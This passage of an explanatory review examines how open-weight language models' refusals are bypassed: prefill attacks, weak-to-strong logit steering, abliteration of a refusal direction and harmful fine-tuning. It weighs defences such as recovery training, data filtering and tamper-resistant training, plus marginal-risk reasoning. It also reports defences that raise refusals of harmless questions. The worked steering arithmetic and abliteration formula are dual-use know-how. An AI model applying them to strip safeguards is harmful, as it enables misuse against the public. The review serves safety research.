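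$$\min_\theta\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

where $h_{\le k}$ is the kept part of the harmful answer and $w$, set to 0.2, is the weight on safety. The first term counts only the refusal's tokens, so the model learns to leave a harmful answer without learning to write one. For half of the examples $k$ was 0, which makes them ordinary refusals, and for the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless instructions $x'$ with the original model's own answers $y'$, to keep its other behaviour in place.

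These examples also avoid the weak training signal at later positions. A shallowly aligned model that is 50 tokens into a harmful answer gives the first word of a refusal almost no probability, so the training signal there is close to its maximum.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already been through Meta's safety training, on only 256 triplets. The table shows attack success rates before and after this fine-tuning. An attack counts as successful only if GPT-4 gave the answer the highest of five harmfulness ratings.

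| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

General ability barely changed. The win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

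The sampling attack drew one answer under each of 49 settings and kept the worst. If all requests were equally hard, the fall in attack success from 54.9% to 11.3% would mean that the chance of any one answer being harmful fell from about 1.6% to 0.24%. An attacker could then get back to 54.9% by drawing about 325 answers instead of 49. On MaliciousInstruct, by the same calculation, getting back to 84.3% would take about 9,000 answers, so the training helped much more there.

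The prefill results are the most impressive, but the longest prefill tested was 40 tokens, and the training had covered up to 100. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested longer ones. It fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests at length, cut off the answers at various depths to make prefills, and checked whether the target model refused within the next 50 tokens. A recovery-trained version of Google's Gemma 2 (9B) refused about 90% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. After 500 tokens, it refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary aligned Gemma refused at most 1.3% of the time. The training still helps at that depth, but the protection weakens beyond the lengths used in training, and an attacker with an uncensored model can write a prefill of any length.

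Recovery training also did little to protect Gemma against some prompt attacks. AutoDAN succeeded on 94% of requests with the training and 92% without it.

### Gradient ascent, and why score steering is harder to stop

Zhao and colleagues tried a blunter defence against their own attack, training Llama-2-13B-Chat with 100 steps of gradient ascent on 200 harmful questions and answers. This raised the loss on those answers, which ordinary training would lower, and so made every token in them less likely. The model kept its general ability, with accuracy on school mathematics falling only from 32.2% to 31.5% when the prompt included one worked example.

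The success rate of attacks that vary the sampling settings fell by 20 to 40 percentage points, while that of weak-to-strong jailbreaking fell by only 5 to 10. Both had started above 90% on most tests of this model, so the sampling attacks probably still worked on at least half of the requests, and weak-to-strong jailbreaking on about nine in ten.

One reason for the difference is that an attacker can increase the strength of steering. In the three-token example of weak-to-strong jailbreaking, the large model's refusal led its compliant opening by 3.8 logits, and the two small models shifted the balance by 5.6 towards compliance. If a defence widens the lead by 2, the odds of a compliant opening against a refusal fall about sevenfold for someone sampling at temperature 1. Steering with $\alpha = 1$ also falls just short, since the shift of 5.6 is less than the new lead of 5.8. With $\alpha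 = 1.5$, the strength Zhao and colleagues used in their main tests, the shift is 8.4 and the compliant opening is about 13 times as likely as the refusal.

The other reason is that steering can act on every token, including those where a recovery-trained model would start to refuse partway through a harmful answer. Whether steering can override this late refusal depends on the small safe model. Suppose the large model has had recovery training and is 30 tokens into a harmful answer, with $\alpha = 1$.

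| | Turn to a refusal | Carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, recovery-trained | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Small unsafe model | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Small safe model, shallow alignment | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Result of steering with that pair | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Small safe model, recovery-trained | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Result of steering with that pair | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If the small safe model is shallowly aligned, the two small models agree by this point, the correction is close to 1, and the refusal gets through. If the small safe model has had the same recovery training, the difference between the small models contains the behaviour the attacker wants to subtract. Developers usually align all the models in a family the same way, so the second case is more likely.

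Deeper alignment might even strengthen emulated disalignment, which contrasts an aligned model with its base model and reverses the difference. Recovery training is meant to increase that difference at later tokens, and Qi and colleagues measured a much larger KL divergence there between the recovery-trained model and its base. The attack would then have a difference to reverse throughout the answer. This follows from the attack's formula, but there seems to be no published test of it.

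The closest evidence comes from a version of Llama 2 given Qi and colleagues' recovery training. JULI, which adjusts the token scores at every step, got past that training, but an attack that used a fixed opening did not.

### Later methods

Several groups have since built on recovery training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) trains a model to refuse after a harmful prefix while randomly disabling the internal signal that normally carries refusal, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, which penalises tokens the base model favours, reports that prefill attacks still succeeded 44.5% of the time on Qwen3-8B, compared with 69.3% to 73.4% for rival methods.

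Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) report the lowest figures for prefill attacks in *From Shallow to Deep*. (They are a different group from the one that devised emulated disalignment.) They trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using Llama 2's internal state at the end of the request. Its accuracy was above 98% at that point but fell almost to chance after a forced compliant opening. They concluded that the opening overwrites the model's record of what the user wanted.

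*Any-Depth Alignment* supports a milder reading. When the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn are inserted into the middle of a harmful answer, a classifier reading the model's state at those tokens identifies harmful answers more than 99.5% of the time. The state at the last ordinary token is less predictive. Information about harmfulness therefore seems to survive the opening, but in a form that a classifier trained at the end of the request misses and that the model doesn't normally act on.

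Zhou and colleagues first train a classifier to give the same verdict on a request whatever text follows it. They then use reinforcement learning, starting the model from a harmful prefix and deducting reward for each further token that the classifier associates with harm, so the model loses the least reward by changing course immediately. The success rate of prefill attacks fell from 27.1% to zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat and also fell to zero on Llama-3.1-8B. Prompt attacks still worked on up to about a quarter of requests. The zero rates may overstate resistance to prefills, because the model had trained on forced openings and a stock compliant phrase is a weak test.

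Lyu and colleagues come closest to training against an opponent. Their earlier experiment showed that a short harmful passage can divert a model even after a long stretch of refusal, so they treat every position in the answer as a possible point of attack. During training, they insert harmful passages at random places in a refusal, pick the one the model is currently most likely to continue, and train the model to return to the refusal from there. This improved resistance to inserted passages and stayed competitive against prefills and common jailbreaks. They present the method as a first implementation, and because it tries only a random sample of insertions, it can miss worse cases.

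Ma and colleagues' ShallowDefend method trains a model to write an explicit decision before it replies, and it targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. With a reward that simply checked the written decision, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen3-8B. The training also made the models refuse more harmless questions, with refusals on XSTest rising from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

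They also tested what happens when someone interferes with the output:

- **Sampling settings.** They drew 12 answers to each of 104 harmful requests under varied settings, and the trained models almost never changed a decision to refuse into one to comply.
- **A forced decision to comply.** The trained models still gave mostly safe replies, while the untrained ones collapsed.
- **A forced refusal followed by a harmful prefill.** The trained Llama held up at first and then weakened gradually. The trained Qwen was soon little better than the untrained one.

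Anyone running the decoder can write arbitrarily far into the model's answer. Ma and colleagues write that the protection does not survive an attacker who can do this, and they place that attacker outside their threat model.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence that does well against a fixed list of attacks may fail against someone who knows how it works. Qi and colleagues warn that future adaptive attacks may get past their method, and two have, a longer prefill and JULI. Ma and colleagues replayed scripted attacks and leave adaptive attackers as an open problem. The main results of Qi, Zhou and Ma and their colleagues include no attack that combines the scores of several models, although the toy arithmetic suggests training is weakest against such attacks. Most of these experiments used models of seven to nine billion parameters that answer without reasoning first, and some recent reasoning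 models resist general prefills better than those do.

*Any-Depth Alignment* proposes a defence that doesn't depend on how deep the training went. Every hundred tokens or so, the decoder inserts the assistant markers into a copy of the text and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If the model refuses, the decoder stops the answer. With a 100-token prefill, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a quarter of the time. With the check, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after a 500-token prefill. But the check is part of the decoder, and the paper concedes that anyone who controls the model can remove it. *Beyond Safe Data*, from June 2026, still calls genuinely deep alignment an open challenge.

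### Leaving less to decode

All of these methods try to stop a model from writing something it is able to write. After their LINT attack, Zhang, Shen and colleagues suggested keeping dangerous material out of the training data, which would leave a decoder nothing to extract.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first passes every document containing fewer than two words from a blocklist, which is over 90% of the data. A small classifier then checks the rest and discards documents it labels as related to biological threats. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more blocklisted words, between 8% and 10% of the total.

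The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version and showed no loss of general ability. They also did not regain the knowledge when the researchers fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, whereas a few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually undo safeguards added after pretraining.

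A filtered model might comply with every request under a hostile decoder, and a judge model might count each answer as a success, even though the details would be guesses. An attack success rate therefore can't show whether filtering works, and tests of the model's knowledge are the better measure.

The filtered models still answered questions well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, blocked this and combined well with filtering. No defence withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the passage could read it without the model, which limits how much the model helps, though it might still explain the passage to a novice.

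An attacker could also try to restore filtered knowledge with a helper model. Zhao and colleagues describe score arithmetic as transferring harmful knowledge from the small model to the large one, but the formula can transfer only knowledge on which the small unsafe and small safe models differ. Suppose the next word should be a technical term, and the filtered large model gives it a probability of 0.01. If both small models give it 0.60, the correction is 1 and the term stays at 0.01. If the small unsafe model gives it 0.60 and the small safe model gives it 0.01, the term rises to 0.60. That matches the small unsafe model's own probability, so the attacker gains nothing over using that model alone. O'Brien and colleagues' main experiments include no attack that combines models' scores, so they don't test this reasoning.

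Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. Other teams filtered toxic text out of training data, and their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that abuse or willingness to help with harm needs no precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from the remaining text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Filtering would therefore do little to prevent the hateful rants that emulated disalignment produced, or compliance with the requests for persuasion in LINT's test set.

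Removing whole documents also discards useful material, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless texts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens instead. The paper adds that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it, so filtering can't help with models already released. O'Brien and colleagues' models were also weak by current standards. They had no instruction training, and the researchers stopped once the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. An experiment at this scale can't rule out that a much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it was allowed to learn.

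## How much risk do decoding attacks add if open weights can be fine-tuned?

Recovery training and its successors protect a model whose weights stay unchanged after release. Anyone who downloads the model can also change its weights, and may find that easier than attacking the decoder. A decoding attack that succeeds on nearly every request can therefore add little risk if the same person could have got the same answers another way.

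### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as a whole as the extent to which they raise the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. A model that recites facts about a pathogen adds little marginal risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

Their framework has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six did not fully cover them. In their own preliminary analyses, from early 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for automated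 searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images, because people could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person.

The same reasoning works one level down, with the weights already public and a decoding attack as the addition. If $A$ is the set of other methods available and $R$ is the resulting harm, the marginal risk of a decoding attack $d$ is

$$R(A \cup \{d\}) - R(A)$$

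The risk that prefills add depends on what other methods people could use. Suppose 100 people want a harmful answer from an open-weight model. Eighty of them could find and run a copy that someone else has altered. Sixty of those 80 could also manage a prefill, as could five of the other 20. Prefills would then raise the number who succeed from 80 to 85. If altered copies didn't exist, prefills would raise it from zero to 65.

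### Ways to change the weights

Fine-tuning is the best-studied alternative to decoding attacks. In a 2024 experiment, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions and answers. The model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of test requests before training, 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Each gradient step adjusted the weights once using a batch of 64 examples, so the model saw each example only about four times over the six steps.

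Fine-tuning worked this fast because the alignment was shallow, so the training had to change little beyond the first few tokens of an answer. A prefill skips those tokens for one answer, while fine-tuning changes their probabilities permanently.

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals from a recent reasoning model. In the OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues gave the company's GPT-OSS-120B an added stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with a little tuning the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA.

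Abliteration edits the weights without this kind of training. The attacker runs the model on harmful and harmless prompts, records its internal state at one layer, and averages the states for each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction $r$. In the version that Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used, the edit to a weight matrix $W$ is

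$$W' = W\,(I - \alpha\, r r^{\top})$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose the internal state has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the refusal direction is (0, 1). With $\alpha = 1$, the edited matrix acts as though the state were (3, 0). The 3, which might carry the topic of the request, gets through, and the 4, which carries the refusal, does not. On an ordinary Llama 3.1 (8B), one such edit lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only from 68.0% to 67.0%.

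Abliteration takes a few hundred prompts and a single GPU, according to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026). Young tested a claim by the developer of a newer variant that the standard method increasingly fails on recent models. The test covered five pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, with the same search budget for each, and counted how many of 972 harmful prompts the edited models still refused. After standard abliteration, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than the older one's. After the newer variant, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher.

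Of these per-pair differences, only the increase for OLMo under the standard methods was clearly larger than the variation between runs. The Gemma difference changed sign depending on the test prompts. Young concludes that resistance depends on the release, the method and the budget, not on how new the model is. The newer variant was run only once per model, and a search longer than the fixed budget might remove more.

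Most people don't need to do any of this, because others have already done it and shared the results. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) lists 3,471 original models with their safety training deliberately removed, all published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had repackaged them into 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, so deleting an original doesn't remove the model. Late in 2025, a new tool reduced abliteration to a single command, and production rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338.

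An earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on the same site, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The two studies used different search and classification methods, so their totals don't show a trend. Downloads were also heavily concentrated. The tenth most downloaded model had about 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least 14% of all downloads of these models.

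### Decoding attacks against altered weights

Zhao and colleagues compared weak-to-strong jailbreaking with fine-tuning the target model directly. The table gives their results on AdvBench.

| Target | Success, fine-tuned | Success, steered | Harm score, fine-tuned | Harm score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13B) | 93.7% | 99.4% | 3.73 | 3.85 |
| Vicuna (13B) | 97.5% | 100.0% | 4.38 | 4.31 |
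| Baichuan (13B) | 97.9% | 99.2% | 4.39 | 4.82 |

Steering had a slightly higher success rate than fine-tuning in every row, but this is weak evidence that it is the stronger attack. The fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 93.7% of the requests, while the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model used for steering answered 96.5%. The larger model should not be that much harder to fine-tune into compliance, unless its training was a little short or the recipe suited the smaller model better. The steering strength was also above 1 and the phrase-list measure of success is loose, so the fairest reading is that the two attacks are tied.

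Struppek and colleagues compared prefill attacks with abliterated versions of three recent models. They sent each harmful request five times to the abliterated models, without a prefill, and got success rates of 78.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Trying all the prefills on the original models gave roughly similar rates, 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking and close to 100% for the other two. But the prefill attacks used 115 attempts per request, so the abliterated models reached similar success rates with far fewer attempts.

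They also had GPT-5.2 compare the best prefilled answer with the abliterated model's best answer and choose the one that was clearer, more complete and deeper. For GPT-OSS-120B, it chose the prefilled answer in 86.9% of cases. For Qwen3-Next, it chose the abliterated model's answer in 85.8% of cases for the Instruct version and 92.2% for the Thinking version. Tailoring the prefills to the Thinking version raised their win rate from 7.8% to 28.5%.

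Picking the best of a larger pool favours the prefills, so the Qwen3-Next result is probably the more reliable of the two. The GPT-OSS result may be due partly to the pool size and partly to damage from the way that particular copy was abliterated. GPT-5.2 graded how the answers read, not whether they were true.

### The case that decoding attacks add little

Fine-tuning and abliteration take little work, and the attacker only has to do them once. After six gradient steps or one edit, the model complies with later requests using an ordinary decoder and ordinary software. A decoding attack has to run on every request. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking keeps three models in memory and runs all three for each token, and the most successful prefills need new text for each request.

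Altered weights are also easy to share. Once someone with some skill has edited a model, thousands of people can download it without needing that skill themselves. A prefill attack produces no altered model to share, although someone could package the attack as a program.

Several decoding attacks also depend on the kind of training or weight editing they are supposed to replace. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking works well only with a small model fine-tuned on harmful examples, and the small network in JULI also needs training on harmful answers. The prefills in the largest study came mostly from a published, abliterated version of Gemma 3, which Struppek and colleagues chose partly because it saved the attacker from having to make one. Someone who has that model could ask it the question directly, and would use the prefill only to get an answer from a more capable model.

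Decoding attacks seem to add little risk for someone with a reasonably powerful computer, who can already download a model altered to remove its safeguards. The strongest counterargument is that a more capable model might not have an altered version yet.

### The case that they add something

A prefill takes a few lines of code and works on the day a model comes out, before anyone has released an altered copy. This advantage doesn't last long, because altered copies now appear quickly.

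Model size is a longer-lasting obstacle to fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues justify their attack by noting that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model takes large-scale training, while steering one takes only the ability to run it. The altered models available do lean towards small ones. In 10a Labs' survey, 41% of entries have three to eight billion parameters, the range that suits consumer hardware. Someone who wants help from a very large model therefore has fewer altered versions to choose from.

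Abliteration weakens this argument a good deal. Finding the refusal direction takes forward passes, which anyone able to run the model can do, and the edit is simple arithmetic on the weights. The comparison above includes an abliterated GPT-OSS-120B, and others have edited a 320-billion-parameter model the same way. Model size therefore gives decoding attacks much less of an advantage over abliteration than over fine-tuning. A test of steering against abliteration on the same large model would settle the point, but none seems to have been published.

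Decoding attacks add more risk when a model is hosted, because customers can't edit its weights and usually can't fine-tune it. If the service accepts prefills, as several do, manipulating the decoder is the only one of these methods still available to them. In the test of planted reasoning and openings described earlier, DeepSeek V4 Flash went from answering none of the harmful requests to answering up to 76%. For a customer without the hardware to run such a model, nearly all of that increase is added risk. The added risk is smaller if the customer can buy access to an uncensored model elsewhere. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that sells such access for as little as $0.20 per million input tokens, though mostly not to the strongest models.

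The provider can also remove this part of the risk, by refusing prefills or checking the finished text.

### Safeguards that protect the weights

Decoding attacks would matter more if developers could block other attacks on open-weight models, such as fine-tuning. Researchers have been trying to build tamper-resistant safeguards, which are meant to keep a model safe after someone modifies it. Kuo and colleagues tested two that are designed to resist fine-tuning.

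TAR imitates the attacker during training. It simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures how harmful the resulting model would be, and adjusts the original weights to make that outcome less harmful. SEAM tries to make the attack backfire. Part of its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}} = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; y^-),\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; y^{\text{ret}})\big)$$

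where $y^-$ is a harmful answer, $y^{\text{ret}}$ is an ordinary one, and the two gradients show how the weights would have to move to change the loss on each. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Training pushes it towards −1, so that an attacker who makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at everything else.

Both defences act on gradient steps. Prefilling and abliteration involve no gradient steps, so there is no reason to expect either defence to stop them, except by making the model refuse more firmly in general. Kuo and colleagues combined a single generic agreeing phrase with abliteration and measured success on harmful questions from BeaverTails. The 3B models are from Llama 3.2 and the 8B models are from Llama 3.1.

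| Model | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, ordinary | 16% | 37% | 59% | 89% |
| 3B, SEAM | 3% | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| 3B, TAR | 6% | 3% | 22% | 13% |
| 8B, ordinary | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| 8B, SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| 8B, TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

The last two columns come close to measuring marginal risk directly. For someone who has already abliterated the model, the prefill adds 30 points on the ordinary 3B model and 39 points with SEAM. It adds two points at most on the 8B models, and it lowers the success rate on the 3B model with TAR. Abliteration is the stronger attack throughout, but the comparison favors it. Abliteration counts as a success if any of up to 96 versions of the edit works on a request, whereas the prefill was one generic phrase of agreement, a strategy that was among the three weakest of the 23 in the largest prefill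 study. The prefill column is therefore a lower bound on what prefilling can achieve.

Two results make TAR's large lead over the other defences in this table less convincing. The 8B model with TAR scored 47.4% on MMLU, against 68.0% for the ordinary model, so some of the safety came with a much weaker model. In a separate comparison using the same benchmark and starting model, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time, compared with 26% in this table.

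Kuo and colleagues also built a defence that simulates abliteration during training. On a small Gemma 3 model, it cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49% and the generic prefill's from 20% to 5%, but the model then refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none. On Llama 3.1 (8B), the defence did not reduce fine-tuning's success rate, which was 76.8% with it and 76.6% without. Adding it to TAR lowered the success rate to 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for abliteration.

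Other groups report stronger results against individual attacks. Young reviews a defence that cut the success rate of one form of abliteration on Llama 3 (8B) from 53% to 10%, and another that adds decoy directions to mislead the attacker's estimate of which direction to remove. Young warns that such defences may become less useful once attackers stop relying on a single direction, and that small changes to an attack can disprove a claim that a defence is durable.

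Defences against harmful fine-tuning have held up less well in independent tests than in tests by their inventors. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that inventors often report resistance to thousands of harmful fine-tuning examples or more. The best result they know of from independent testers is several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker minutes and cost tens of dollars. *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models against nine tampering attacks, also found that current defences added during alignment mostly failed.

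None of these safeguards is yet strong enough to make attackers switch from changing the weights to manipulating decoding. If one became strong enough, the prefill in the example of 100 people would add up to 65 successes instead of five, and a developer who had tested only fine-tuning would miss the increase.

### What developers test before release

Most developers don't report testing modified versions of their models. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025, up to mid-October. The documentation for six families mentioned safety in choosing the training data, none of it mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only the GPT-OSS documentation reported tests of a deliberately modified model. Companies may do more than they document, and the review doesn't cover later releases.

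Wallace and colleagues trained a gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, and also trained it on biology tasks with a web browser and hacking exercises with a computer terminal. They assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. OpenAI reasoned that an outsider could do the same, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

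The biology results show why testing only the released model is misleading. The released GPT-OSS-120B scored 0 on one set of written questions about creating biological threats because it refused them all, but after the malicious training it scored above the human expert baseline. It stayed below the experts on a harder skill, finding errors in laboratory procedures. Overall, it fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level, and was only slightly ahead of existing open-weight models in biology. The hacking training barely improved the model's performance.

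OpenAI released GPT-OSS after concluding that the marginal risk was small. Its researchers acknowledge that they did not give the rival open-weight models the same malicious training, so they underestimated what those models could do. This made the added risk from GPT-OSS look larger than it was, which is the safer direction for the error.

The published tests did not try decoding attacks as a way around GPT-OSS's refusals. The researchers considered repeated sampling of GPT-OSS only as a way to improve its performance. For example, they estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking exercises. They also used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get answers from rival models that refused.

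Leaving decoding attacks out of a worst-case estimate is defensible. A model fine-tuned to refuse almost nothing has almost no refusals left to bypass, and prefills tend to lower accuracy or leave it unchanged. If the fine-tuned version isn't dangerous, a decoding attack on the released version is unlikely to be.

But a worst-case estimate doesn't show how little effort an ordinary user needs to get harmful answers. OpenAI measured a model that refuses and one that experts had retrained at great expense, but not what a person could do with a downloaded copy and a few lines of code. Six months after the release, Struppek and colleagues showed that such a person could get harmful answers to at least 99% of their test requests. A developer could run that test in an afternoon. It would be most informative for a model that is dangerous when fine-tuned, because the ease of the attack would then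 determine how many people could use the model's dangerous capabilities.

Repeated findings of low marginal risk can also mislead. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a high level of risk without any single release seeming to matter, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. The same problem arises with attacks. Prefills add little because abliteration exists, abliteration adds little because fine-tuning exists, and fine-tuning adds little because altered copies can already be downloaded. Each judgement is correct, but a developer who used them to decide what to fix would leave all three attacks unaddressed.
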